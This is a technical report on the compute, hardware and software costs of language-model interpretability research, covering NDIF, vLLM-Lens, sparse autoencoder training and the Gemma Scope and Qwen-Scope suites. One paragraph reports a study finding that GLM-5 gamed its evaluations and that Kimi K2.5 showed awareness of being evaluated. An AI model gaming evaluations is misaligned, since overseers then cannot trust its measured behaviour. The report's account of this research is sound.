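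Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues installed private copies of both systems on a server with one GPU. Both took about the same time to run a prompt without edits, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it made the edit and calculated the score on the server. The NDIF team ran this benchmark itself, without a real swarm of volunteers, but the result is consistent with the two designs. A real swarm would probably be slower, since activations would also have to cross the internet between layers. Unlike NDIF, though, a volunteer network doesn't depend on a single institution.

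### Which models researchers were studying

To help make the case for NDIF, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that most studied weak models. They started from the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of the field and removed surveys, tutorials, papers from before 2019, and papers that studied only closed or custom-made models. In 2019 and 2020, the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied in the papers. By 2024, the ratio had grown to 10.3.

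A review's reference list is a biased sample because it favours papers that other researchers have found useful, and a clean result on GPT-2 may well be more useful than a messy one on a model a hundred times the size. Some older models had no MMLU score, so the paper estimated one from models of similar size.

There are signs that work on the largest models has increased since 2024, when the count stopped. *vLLM-Lens* cites a 2026 study by Read and colleagues of two open models, GLM-5 with about 750 billion parameters and Kimi K2.5 with a trillion. They found that GLM-5 gamed its evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 showed awareness of being evaluated, but found neither in smaller models. If that holds up, researchers who use only small models will miss some of the behaviour that matters most for safety. But this is only one study, and it doesn't show how many teams now work at this scale.

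### What NDIF offers now

NDIF is free. To send requests, a researcher installs nnsight and registers for a key. NDIF's *The Fabric* explains that people who don't write code can run experiments in Workbench, a browser application.

NDIF's *Get Started* mentions several sizes of Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek-R1 models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* shows Llama-3.1-405B, gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. None of these is recent by the standards of late 2026, but users can ask NDIF to load other open models, including checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of its training. A team could use checkpoints to find out when a mechanism first appears.

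The hardware is part of Delta, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, and consists of machines with Nvidia H200 and A40 GPUs. An unofficial copy of NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200s and six machines with four A40s each. If that is right, NDIF has 32 GPUs.

Eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total. Llama-3.1-405B needs 810 gigabytes at 16 bits, and DeepSeek-R1 needs about 670 at 8 bits, so the machine can hold either but not both. The same copy of the page marks Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and the two larger models as "warm", which presumably means that hot models stay loaded and warm ones load on request. At the speed the paper measured for Llama-3.1-70B, loading the 405-billion-parameter model would take about four minutes. A team using Llama-3.1-405B and a team using DeepSeek-R1 would have to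 take turns, and neither could use a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits.

Eligibility is a harder limit than hardware for many teams. nnsight works anywhere on a team's own machines, but NDIF reserves its computing resources for educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. They sign in through CILogin, which accepts university accounts. The sign-up instructions seem to contradict these restrictions by describing all models as open for public use, but lmprobe's *Remote Execution*, the documentation of an independent tool that trains probes through NDIF, also warns that access is limited to the United States. A team elsewhere will probably need a US collaborator, and even a US start-up would need to check whether its work counts as research.

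The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant for NDIF. NSF pays such awards in stages. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record, shows that NSF had committed $6,191,643 by August 2025, up from $1,609,400 at the start. The award runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. A doctoral student who starts a thesis using NDIF in autumn 2026 could easily still need it after the award ends.

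If NDIF lost its funding, somebody else could start a replacement, because the server code is public. Running two servers with eight H100s each all year for Llama-3.1-405B would cost about $384,000, at $2.74 an hour per GPU. The replacement would also need staff. NDIF lists five professors, three software engineers and an outreach manager. A foundation or a group of universities could afford this, but a small team could not and would have to go back to renting hardware by the hour.

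NDIF also cannot host models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, whose developers keep the weights private.

### Editing activations in fast inference engines

Renting hardware by the hour has become more practical because researchers can now edit activations inside vLLM. In 2024, when this wasn't possible, they often had to generate text with vLLM and then run it again through Hugging Face's much slower code to see the activations.

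vLLM owes some of its speed to dynamic batching. It collects tokens from many requests and sends them through the model together, and the mixture changes from moment to moment. A hook attached to a layer therefore sees a pile of tokens from different prompts. vLLM-Lens, a plugin published on the UK government's GitHub account, solves this by reading the engine's own records of which tokens belong to which request. If one request asks for a steering vector, the plugin adds the vector to that request's tokens and leaves the rest alone. It copies any activations that users have asked for into ordinary memory and returns them along with the text.

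This is close to the parallel sharing planned in the NDIF paper. Requests with probes, requests with steering and requests with no edits can go through the model in the same pass.

The plugin's developers tested it by generating 1,000 answers with OPT-30B while recording one layer's activations at every token. They found it 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's code, 10.6 times as fast as version 0.6.3 of nnsight running on vLLM, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. Recording the activations made vLLM about 20 per cent slower than without the plugin. In the NDIF team's comparison, the libraries patched larger models at nearly the same speed, but that test timed single passes through the model. vLLM was built to generate long answers to many prompts, so a large gap in the plugin test is not surprising.

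The comparison with nnsight needs more caution. The vLLM-Lens developers ran all the tests on the cluster where they had tuned their tool, and they acknowledge this may have biased the results. They also tried an unfinished version of nnsight, which was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four. PyPI now lists version 0.8.4 of *nnsight*, so the tenfold gap has probably shrunk or disappeared.

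The speed makes experiments on very large models more affordable. The developers ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples with Kimi K2.5 in 4 minutes and 26 seconds, using four machines with four H100s each. At the rental prices used earlier, that run would cost between $3 and $4, although a team would also pay for time spent loading the model and fixing mistakes. Kimi K2.5's trillion parameters don't fit on sixteen H100s at 16 bits, so the developers must have used a compressed version.

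vLLM-Lens works only on the residual stream for now. It is well suited to probes and steering vectors, but the edit that turned "truth" into "lie" changed three neurons inside an MLP sublayer, and a user would have to add a new hook for that. nnsight can make such edits anywhere in a model, on NDIF or on a team's own machines. So a team with a US connection can try an unusual experiment on Llama-3.1-405B for nothing, if it is willing to queue. A team without one can still run probes on even larger models, but it has to pay for the servers, and it may have to extend the software before it can do much else.

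## What it costs to train a sparse autoencoder

Probes, steering vectors and patching cost little beyond the activations they use, which a team can collect on rented GPUs or through NDIF. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) costs more because someone first has to train it on activations from millions or billions of tokens. For a small model, this can take minutes on a single GPU. By contrast, training the more than 2,000 SAEs that Google DeepMind released as Gemma Scope took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

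### Encoder, decoder and loss

Take the activation above "le" in the Space Needle prompt, a list of $n$ numbers, and call it $x$. An SAE's encoder turns it into $M$ numbers, one for each latent, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The dictionary width $M$ is usually much larger than $n$. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds the pattern that one latent responds to, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds the direction that this latent contributes. If a latent is active at strength 5, the decoder adds five times that latent's column to the sum. The two $b$ terms are learned offsets.

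With more latents than numbers to rebuild, an SAE that used all its latents at once could reconstruct $x$ easily and explain nothing. Training therefore minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S\big(f(x)\big)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term, $S$, measures how heavily the SAE uses its latents. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much weight $S$ gets. A higher $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse.

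The main variants differ in the function $\sigma$ and in how they keep the latents sparse.

| Variant | What $\sigma$ does to each encoder output $z$ | Sparsity penalty $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | replaces negative values with 0 | sum of the latents' strengths (L1) |
| TopK | keeps the $K$ largest values, sets the rest to 0 | none |
| JumpReLU | keeps $z$ if it exceeds that latent's threshold $\theta$, otherwise 0 | number of active latents (L0) |

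Suppose the encoder produces 5, 2, 0.3 and −1 for four latents. ReLU keeps the first three. TopK with $K = 2$ keeps the 5 and the 2, and so does JumpReLU if every threshold is 1. On a token where only one output exceeds 1, JumpReLU keeps one latent while TopK still keeps two.

ReLU is the oldest variant and has two known faults. Its penalty increases with the strength of each active latent, so the SAE learns to understate them all. As Brzozowski and Chung (2026) describe in *Aligned Training*, the SAE can also halve its latents' activations and double the length of its decoder columns, which halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers prevent this by fixing the columns' length at 1 or by including that length in the penalty. TopK avoids both faults. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B and found that TopK reduced the average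 number of active latents from about 150 to 50 while reconstructing the activations at least as well as ReLU.

JumpReLU is harder to train because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active latents the same, so that number provides no useful gradient. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) use an approximate gradient computed from the encoder outputs very close to the threshold. They chose JumpReLU for its slightly better trade-off between sparsity and error. He and colleagues trained with TopK, which let them fix the number of active latents in advance. They then replaced the top-$K$ rule with a threshold that leaves $K$ latents active on average, and the SAEs performed almost identically.

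The choice hardly affects the budget in a standard implementation, since the two matrices do nearly all the arithmetic in every variant.

### From text to a trained dictionary

Training takes five steps.

1. Run the language model over ordinary text. He and colleagues used SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, code, books and papers, and cut each document to 1,024 tokens.
2. Copy out the activation at the chosen site, meaning one point in one layer, for every token. Both teams leave out the markers at the start and end of a text.
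3. Shuffle the activations. Tokens from one document give similar activations, so an unshuffled batch would contain little variety. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled in blocks of about a million. They suspected that a more thorough shuffle wouldn't help, but did not test this.
4. Store the activations on disk, or pass them straight to the SAE.
5. Train the SAE on one batch after another. Lieberum and colleagues used batches of 4,096 activations and raised $\lambda$ gradually from zero over the first 10,000 batches. They also rescaled the activations, whose size can differ between layers by orders of magnitude, so that the same settings would work everywhere.

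Researchers usually repeat the last step with several values of $\lambda$ or $K$ to offer a choice between sparser dictionaries and more accurate ones. This is why Gemma Scope has more than 2,000 SAEs for about 450 combinations of model, site and width.

### Counting the operations

Computing work is measured in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. When a language model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum, which makes about 2 FLOPs per parameter. For a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $T$ tokens,

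$$C_{\text{collect}} \approx 2NT$$

The SAE's encoder and decoder each contain $nM$ weights, or $2nM$ together, so reconstructing one activation takes $4nM$ FLOPs. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, $8nM$. Hence

$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 12\,nMT$$

Storing the activations of one site at $b$ bytes per number takes

$$\text{storage} = T \times n \times b$$

Gemma 2 9B has 9 billion parameters, and each of its activations is a vector of 3,584 numbers. The formulas give the following results for a dictionary of 131,072 latents trained on 8 billion tokens and stored at 32 bits (4 bytes) per number.

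| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | 2 × 9 billion × 8 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs |
| Training | 12 × 3,584 × 131,072 × 8 billion | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs |
| Storing | 8 billion × 3,584 × 4 bytes | 115 terabytes |

These results agree with those of Lieberum and colleagues. They report about 100 tebibytes of storage for one site, and 115 terabytes is 104 tebibytes. They trained on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and eight TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 in 45 milliseconds. The formula gives 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOPs per batch, so each chip must have done about 64 trillion per second. That is 52 per cent of Google's rating for the chip, 123 trillion, and close to the 50.8 per cent that Lieberum and colleagues report. At this speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours.

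If a rented H100 sustains 400 trillion FLOPs per second, about 40 per cent of the peak Nvidia quotes for 16-bit arithmetic, collecting the same activations would take 100 hours and cost $274 to $353 at the rental prices given earlier. Training would take 31 hours and cost $86 to $111.

So running the language model takes three times as much compute as training the dictionary. The two take equal compute when the dictionary has $M = N/6n$ latents, which is about 420,000 for Gemma 2 9B, and most dictionaries are narrower than that. A team that needs activations only from a middle layer can stop the model there and save roughly half the compute used to collect them. A complete pass yields activations for every site in the model, so a team that wants dictionaries at every site can use the same pass for all of them.

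### The price of Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope covers three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers), plus a few layers of a larger model. Lieberum and colleagues report that the project used over 20 per cent as much compute as training GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes) of activations.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. Training a language model takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token (2 to process the token and 4 to calculate how to adjust the parameters), so GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs. Gemma Scope used about a fifth of that, or 6.3 × 10²² FLOPs, almost all of which must have gone into training the SAEs. By the same formula, training one SAE for every combination of model, site and width in Gemma Scope takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs. With four or five sparsity levels per combination,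 the total is around 5 × 10²². Collecting each model's activations once would add only about 10²¹. Tuning and failed runs presumably account for much of the rest.

The next table converts both totals into money. It assumes the same speed of 400 trillion FLOPs per second and a storage price of $20 per terabyte per month, close to what the big cloud providers have long listed for standard storage.

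| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 44,000 H100-hours | $120,000–154,000 |
| Storage for 10 days | 22,500 terabytes | $150,000 |
| Storage for 30 days | 22,500 terabytes | $450,000 |
| Storage for 100 days | 22,500 terabytes | $1.5 million |

On these assumptions, storage costs more than computing once the team has kept the full set for eight to ten days. If storage cost only $5 per terabyte, it would take four to six weeks to overtake computing. A team with more time could lower the bill by working through the sites one at a time and deleting each site's activations before collecting the next.

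Lieberum and colleagues nonetheless calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them, and they expected this to hold in general. It doesn't hold at the prices above. Regenerating the activations for one site of Gemma 2 9B costs $274 to $353, while storing them costs $76 a day, so storage becomes more expensive within five days. For the claim to hold even over ten days, storage would have to cost less than a dollar per terabyte per month. Google, which owns its disks, may well pay that little, but a small team renting from a cloud provider pays more.

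These prices don't reflect the benefit of being able to reuse stored activations. The Gemma Scope team could look at a finished SAE, change $\lambda$ and train another without running the language model again. A team that generates activations during training has to choose its settings in advance or run the model again.

Fast disks add to the cost. A batch of 4,096 activations takes up 59 megabytes, so a single training run that reads one every 45 milliseconds needs 1.3 gigabytes per second. Lieberum and colleagues built shared servers so that several runs on the same site could use each batch the servers read.

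### Training without storing anything

He and colleagues did without disk storage by generating the activations during training. The language model and the SAE take turns on the same GPU:

1. Llama-3.1-8B processes text until a buffer in memory is full of activations.
2. The SAE trains on activations drawn from the buffer in random order.
3. When the SAE has used up half of them, the language model refills the buffer, the program shuffles it, and training continues.

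They report that a single A100 is enough for a model of this size, and the memory figures make that plausible. At 16 bits, the model takes 16 gigabytes. An SAE with 131,072 latents has 1.07 billion weights, which take about 17 gigabytes including the values that training stores for each one. A buffer of a million activations takes another 8. Together they fill about half of an 80-gigabyte card. With more GPUs, He and colleagues put a copy of the language model on each card because generating activations is slow, and split the SAE across the cards because it takes up a lot of memory.

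Storing 8 billion activations from this model would take 66 terabytes, even at 16-bit precision. He et al. estimate that only about 2 terabytes are needed, but at 8 kilobytes per activation, that holds 250 million activations, so the estimate can't apply to a training run as long as those used for Gemma Scope.

The method repeats computation whenever a team trains several dictionaries. He et al. trained dictionaries of two widths at each site, 32,768 and 131,072 latents, and generated the same activations again for each. They estimate that this redundant generation was one to two times what storage would have required. That estimate counts only repeats at the same site. A pass through Llama-3.1-8B produces activations at all 128 sites they covered, and a run that trains on one site discards the activations from the rest.

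Even a single training run that computes activations as it goes uses most of its arithmetic on the language model, which takes 16 billion FLOPs per token if every layer runs. Training the narrower dictionary takes 1.6 billion FLOPs per token and the wider one 6.4 billion, so the narrower dictionary accounts for less than a tenth of the run's total. For a small team, computing activations during training is usually still a better deal than storing them, because it replaces a large storage bill with extra hours on a GPU the team has already rented.

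### What recent projects spent

Three papers from 2026 report how long their SAEs took to train. Brzozowski and Chung tested a new training method on two small models. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained SAEs to examine the tests that researchers use to compare them. Jing, Dai and colleagues, in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, used SAEs to choose and order the math problems they trained a language model on. The rental costs below use the H100 prices given earlier. They are upper limits for the A100, an older and usually cheaper card.

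| Project | Model | Width | Training data | GPU time for each SAE | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brzozowski and Chung | Pythia 160M or Gemma 2 2B | 4,000–65,000 | 50 million tokens | 13 minutes, H100 | under $1 |
| Chanin | none (synthetic activations) | 4,096 | 200 million activations | 20–30 minutes, H100 | $1–2 |
| Chanin | Gemma 2 2B | 32,768 | 300 million tokens | 3 hours, H100 | $8–11 |
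| Chanin | Gemma 2 2B | 32,768 | 1.5 billion tokens | 12 hours, H100 | $33–42 |
| Jing and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 64 × activation size | 80 gigabytes of text | 116 hours, A100 | under $410 |
| Jing and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 × activation size | 80 gigabytes of text | 352 hours, A100 | under $1,250 |

Most of the difference in training time comes from the amount of training data. Chanin's longest runs used 30 times as many tokens as Brzozowski and Chung's and took 55 times as long. Per billion tokens, Chanin's took 8 H100-hours and Brzozowski and Chung's took 4.3, a much smaller difference. Brzozowski and Chung's 13 minutes can only be a rough average, because they give that one figure for two models of very different sizes and for widths from 4,000 to 65,000.

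The synthetic runs show that the language model normally accounts for much of the training time. Chanin generated the activations for these runs from a known list of directions, to check whether an SAE recovers them. Without a language model to run, training took about 2 hours per billion activations, although the narrower width also reduced the time.

Jing and colleagues' figures are harder to explain. At about four bytes per token, 80 gigabytes of text is roughly 20 billion tokens. Processing that many in 116 hours would require an A100 to run at its theoretical peak throughout, so they probably used fewer tokens or a training program that skips inactive latents. The second SAE took three times as long as the first, even though its model is slightly smaller and its dictionary is narrower, being 64 times the length of a shorter activation. They trained the first on four GPUs and the second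 on eight. Splitting the work across more GPUs may have made it less efficient, but they give no reason for the longer time.

At the assumed speed of 400 trillion FLOPs per second, the formulas predict about 6 hours for 1.5 billion tokens on Gemma 2 2B, but Chanin's runs took twice as long. A team should therefore treat the prices derived here as optimistic. It should also budget for more than one run, because Chanin estimates that the whole project, including exploratory experiments, used two to three times the computing time of the experiments in the paper.

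Even with those allowances, training one SAE for a small open-weight model costs less than a day's wages in most of these cases. The software also comes from several sources. Chanin used SAELens, Brzozowski and Chung adapted the dictionary_learning library, Jing and colleagues used OpenSAE, and He and colleagues published their own training code. Training a single SAE on a model of this size passes the commodity test, but training a collection on the scale of Gemma Scope does not, because no small team can easily spend several hundred thousand dollars on it.

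### How cost grows with width

Wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better for the same number of active latents, as He and colleagues found on Llama-3.1-8B. Their latents can also be more specific. The wide dictionary at layer 15 had a latent for Brexit, while the closest latent in the narrow one responded to historical movements in general.

Widening a dictionary increases total compute by a much smaller proportion when the team also has to generate the activations. If a team trains one dictionary on Gemma 2 9B and generates its activations during training, going from 16,384 to 131,072 latents multiplies the compute for training the dictionary by eight but raises the total by only 26 per cent, because the language model accounts for most of it. If the team already has the activations, the same step multiplies the total by eight.

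Wider dictionaries also need more data. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced TopK SAEs in 2024, found that the number of tokens needed before a dictionary stops improving grows roughly as $M^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $M^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. Since the work per token grows in proportion to $M$, the total training work grows as

$$C_{\text{train}} \propto M \times M^{0.6} = M^{1.6}$$

Doubling the width then triples the training cost, and an eightfold increase multiplies it by 28.

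Lieberum and colleagues increased the data more slowly than this. They used 4 billion tokens for 16,384 latents and 16 billion for about a million, so a dictionary 64 times as wide got 4 times as many tokens, not the 12 times that the rule from GPT-2 small would require. Their widest dictionaries may have trained on too few tokens to reach their best performance, or the narrowest may have trained for longer than necessary.

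In the same year, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude 3 Sonnet to study how best to divide a fixed compute budget between width and training time. The lowest achievable loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the budget reduced it by about the same proportion. The best width and the best number of training steps both increased with the budget, the width slightly faster.

A team can use these laws to estimate when extra spending will stop reducing the loss by much. They are less helpful for deciding how much to spend, because a lower loss does not guarantee more useful latents. In Chanin's 1.5-billion-token runs, reconstruction kept improving, but scores on two common tests of usefulness often fell. Chanin blames the tests rather than the dictionaries, so a team has no reliable sign that it has trained for long enough.

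### Cheaper ways to train

Using fewer tokens saves the most, because it reduces the compute needed both to collect activations and to train the SAE. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary language models with ones that generate text by filling in masked words over several rounds. They trained 36 SAEs for each of four models with seven to eight billion parameters, typically covering six layers at six sparsity levels. Each SAE had 16,000 latents and was trained on 150 million tokens, about a fiftieth of the number used for most Gemma Scope SAEs. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the formulas give less than 2 H100-hours per SAE, or $5 to $6.

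In the same example, training all 36 SAEs takes 63 hours and costs $173 to $222 if each needs its own pass through the language model, but takes under 5 hours and costs $13 to $17 if they share one pass. Memory limits how many SAEs with wider dictionaries can share a pass. An SAE with 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B takes about 15 gigabytes during training, so an 80-gigabyte card has room for the language model and three SAEs, provided the buffer is kept in the computer's ordinary memory. Training one SAE at each of the model's 126 sites would cost $45,000 to $58,000 with separate passes, or $22,000 to $29,000 if three SAEs share each pass.

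Neighbouring layers can also share a dictionary. Their residual-stream vectors have the same length and differ only by what the layers in between add, so they contain much of the same information. Training one dictionary for every three layers would reduce the 42 residual-stream dictionaries of Gemma 2 9B to 14. A shared dictionary is less accurate, though, because it has to fit several layers at once and may miss what is specific to each.

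A team that studies one subject could train its SAE only on text about that subject. Suppose 16,384 latents and 200 million tokens of legal text are enough to study how Gemma 2 9B handles contracts. By the same formulas, training the SAE takes 2.6 H100-hours and costs $7 to $9, compared with $360 to $463 for 131,072 latents and 8 billion tokens of general text. But an SAE learns directions only for what appears in its training data, so this one would probably have no latent for something that legal text rarely mentions, even if the model's answer about a contract depends on it.

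Some savings come from wasting fewer latents. In ordinary ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 latents, Brzozowski and Chung found that roughly 20 per cent never became active on any text. These dead latents still take up memory and computing time. Their remedy ties each latent's encoder row $e_i$ to its decoder column $d_i$, so that the product $e_i \cdot d_i$ always equals 1. During training, the program adjusts a free list of numbers $a_i$ and computes the encoder row from it:

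$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\, d_i$$

Multiplying both sides by $d_i$ confirms that the product is 1. The method reduced dead latents to nearly zero and improved reconstruction, with no extra setting to tune. The gains held at both 50 million and 500 million tokens, though only on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. He et al. used a simpler method for TopK, starting with $K$ at 4,096, the length of the activation, and lowering it to 50 over the first tenth of training. Without this, many latents stayed inactive for the first third of the run, although the final error was the same.

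Teams may not need to train new sparse autoencoders when a developer turns a base model into a chat assistant. Zhengfu He and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to its instruction-tuned version and found no significant loss of quality, except at the last layer. They caution that this may be because small errors matter less in chat text.

The cheapest option is to use a dictionary that someone else has trained. Jing and colleagues used 468 A100-hours to train their two SAEs, 14 times as many as they used for the data selection that required one of them. When they began, nobody had published SAEs for the Qwen models. The Qwen-Scope project has since released some, so a team starting the same work today could probably skip that training.

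## Pretrained sparse autoencoder suites

Google DeepMind, Alibaba and several smaller groups have released trained SAEs that anyone can download. A suite is a set of SAEs for one model family, usually with at least one for every layer. Each SAE is a file of trained weights without labels, so a team still has to find out what the latents respond to. The team also needs the exact model whose activations the SAE was trained to reconstruct.

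### A worked example on Gemma 3

*Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announces Google DeepMind's newest suite, shows the effect of amplifying a set of pirate latents in Gemma 3. The model's answer normally starts with an explanation that a language model has no personal preferences. With the latents amplified, the model answers as a pirate who loves plundering for treasure.

A small team could try this on the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, which takes up 8 gigabytes at 16 bits and fits on a gaming card. The usual way to load a dictionary is SAELens, an open library from Decode Research. After loading the model with TransformerLens, the team runs:

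```python
from sae_lens import SAE

sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release="gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post",
    sae_id="layer_17_width_16k_l0_medium")

_, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)
x = cache["blocks.17.hook_resid_post"]
f = sae.encode(x)
strengths, numbers = f[0, -1].topk(10)
```

The first name selects the model ("it" means instruction-tuned, the chat version) and the site, here the residual stream at the end of a layer. The second selects the layer, the width and the number of active latents. These names are easy to get wrong. The sample code on Google's model card, *Gemma Scope 2*, specifies layer 12 from this folder, but the folder covers only four layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists them as 9, 17, 22 and 29. SAELens' online list of dictionaries gives the valid names.

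For each token, `x` holds 2,560 numbers and `f` holds the strengths of 16,384 latents. At the "medium" setting, about 30 to 60 of these strengths are above zero on a typical token. The last line selects the ten strongest latents at the end of the prompt. The researcher should ignore the start-of-text marker, because the SAE was never trained on it.

To find pirate latents, the researcher can run some sentences of pirate talk and the same sentences in plain English, then compare each latent's average strength:

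$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{pirate}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{plain}}$$

Suppose one latent averages 40 on the pirate sentences and 0 on the plain ones, while another averages 25 and 20. The second probably responds to ships or the sea, which both versions mention, so the first is the better candidate.

The next step is to look the candidate up on Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each latent in the suites it hosts. The page shows passages that strongly activate the latent and usually a short explanation, often written by an AI model. Users can find a latent by its number or search the explanations for a word such as "pirate", all without a GPU. For some suites they can also type in new text and see which latents respond. Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page has this feature turned off, so users of Alibaba's suite have to ask for it or run the model themselves.

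Once the researcher has chosen latent $i$, a hook can set its strength to any value $s$:

$$x' = x + (s - f_i)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder column. Setting $s$ to 0 switches the latent off, and setting it to 80 doubles a latent that was at 40. In code:

```python
def set_latent(activation, hook):
    f_i = sae.encode(activation)[..., i]
    return activation + (s - f_i)[..., None] * sae.W_dec[i]
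```

The formula leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE doesn't reconstruct. If the researcher instead replaced $x$ with the SAE's reconstruction, errors unrelated to pirates might change the model's answer. Finding a good value for $s$ takes some trial and error, since a low value may have no visible effect and a very high one produces gibberish.

Alibaba's researchers use a simpler version that adds a fixed multiple of $d_i$ regardless of the current strength. In one example from the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a Qwen3 model replied partly in Chinese to an English prompt. The team ranked the latents by strength, found a strong one for Chinese text (number 6159), and suppressed it, after which the answer stayed in English. Amplifying another latent, number 36398, made the model continue a modern Chinese story in a classical style. These are single, hand-picked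 cases, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

### Choosing a dictionary

Gemma Scope 2 offers many dictionaries for the same activation. For finding and steering behaviours, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream dictionaries from the four selected layers, with about 262,000 latents and the medium setting. Google's card also suggests a width of about 65,000. The example above uses the narrowest width to keep the dictionary small. Its two matrices hold 84 million weights and take up about a third of a gigabyte at 32 bits, compared with 5.4 gigabytes for the widest recommended dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues found that running the first Gemma Scope's dictionaries at 16 bits instead of 32 made a negligible difference, so a team can halve these sizes.

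A wider dictionary is not always more useful, because it often splits one general latent into several specific ones, and the researcher then has to find and change them all. To help people study this splitting, Lieberum and colleagues released dictionaries of six widths, from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, for one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B.

McDougall and colleagues also trained some dictionaries more than once from different random starting points. If a pirate latent appears in every copy, it is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

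### What the main suites contain

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Models | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B |
| Base or chat | base, plus three layers of the 9B chat model | base | both | base, except Qwen3.5-27B (chat) |
| Layers | all, but only three of the 27B model | all | all | all |
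| Sites | attention, MLP, residual stream | attention, MLP, residual stream | attention, MLP, residual stream | residual stream |
| Widths | 16,000 to 1 million | 32,000 and 128,000 | 16,000 to 1 million | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Training text | same mix as Gemma 1's pretraining text | SlimPajama (public) | same mix as Gemma 3's pretraining text, plus chats | Qwen's in-house pretraining text |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | see repository | CC-BY-4.0 | Qwen's own |

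The suites are hard to compare by size because their makers count SAEs differently. Gemma Scope has over 2,000 SAEs, or over 400 if those that differ only in sparsity are counted as one. Llama Scope's total of 256 includes 64 transcoders. The Qwen Team counts 14 "groups", each covering every layer of one model at one width and sparsity level, for a total of 544 SAEs. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind provides at least four SAEs at each site in each layer. The five models have 188 layers in total, so the base and chat versions together have about 4,500 SAEs, not counting transcoders and the extra dictionaries for selected layers.

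Qwen-Scope is the only one of the four that covers mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many of the largest open models have this design. But its dictionaries cover only the residual stream, so they can't show directly what a particular attention or MLP sublayer added.

An SAE's training text affects which kinds of text it works well on. Lieberum and colleagues replaced activations in the Gemma 2 models with the SAEs' reconstructions and measured how much worse the models predicted different kinds of text. Predictions worsened least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They suspect this is because the SAEs' training text was mostly English. A team studying how Gemma handles Polish would probably get worse reconstructions than the published averages.

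Llama Scope is the only one of the four suites whose training text is public. Its training code is also public, so anyone with enough computing power could retrain it.

Users may modify both Gemma suites and use them commercially as long as they credit Google. The licence covers only the dictionaries, and Gemma 2 has separate terms. Qwen's model card for one Qwen-Scope dictionary lists the licence as "other" and links to the company's own terms, which a start-up should read before building a dictionary into a product.

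### Smaller releases

Several other groups have released or announced dictionaries. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. It tested them partly by steering the models towards behaviours such as melancholy or talking like a pirate and having Claude 3.5 Sonnet score the answers from 0 to 10.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a suite on the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. The suite covers three sites in every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models, but only the residual stream in layers 0 to 8 of the 8B model. In June 2026 they promised to release the weights "in the coming months". Because the training text was educational web pages rather than conversations, the autoencoders may have few latents for things that occur mainly in chats.

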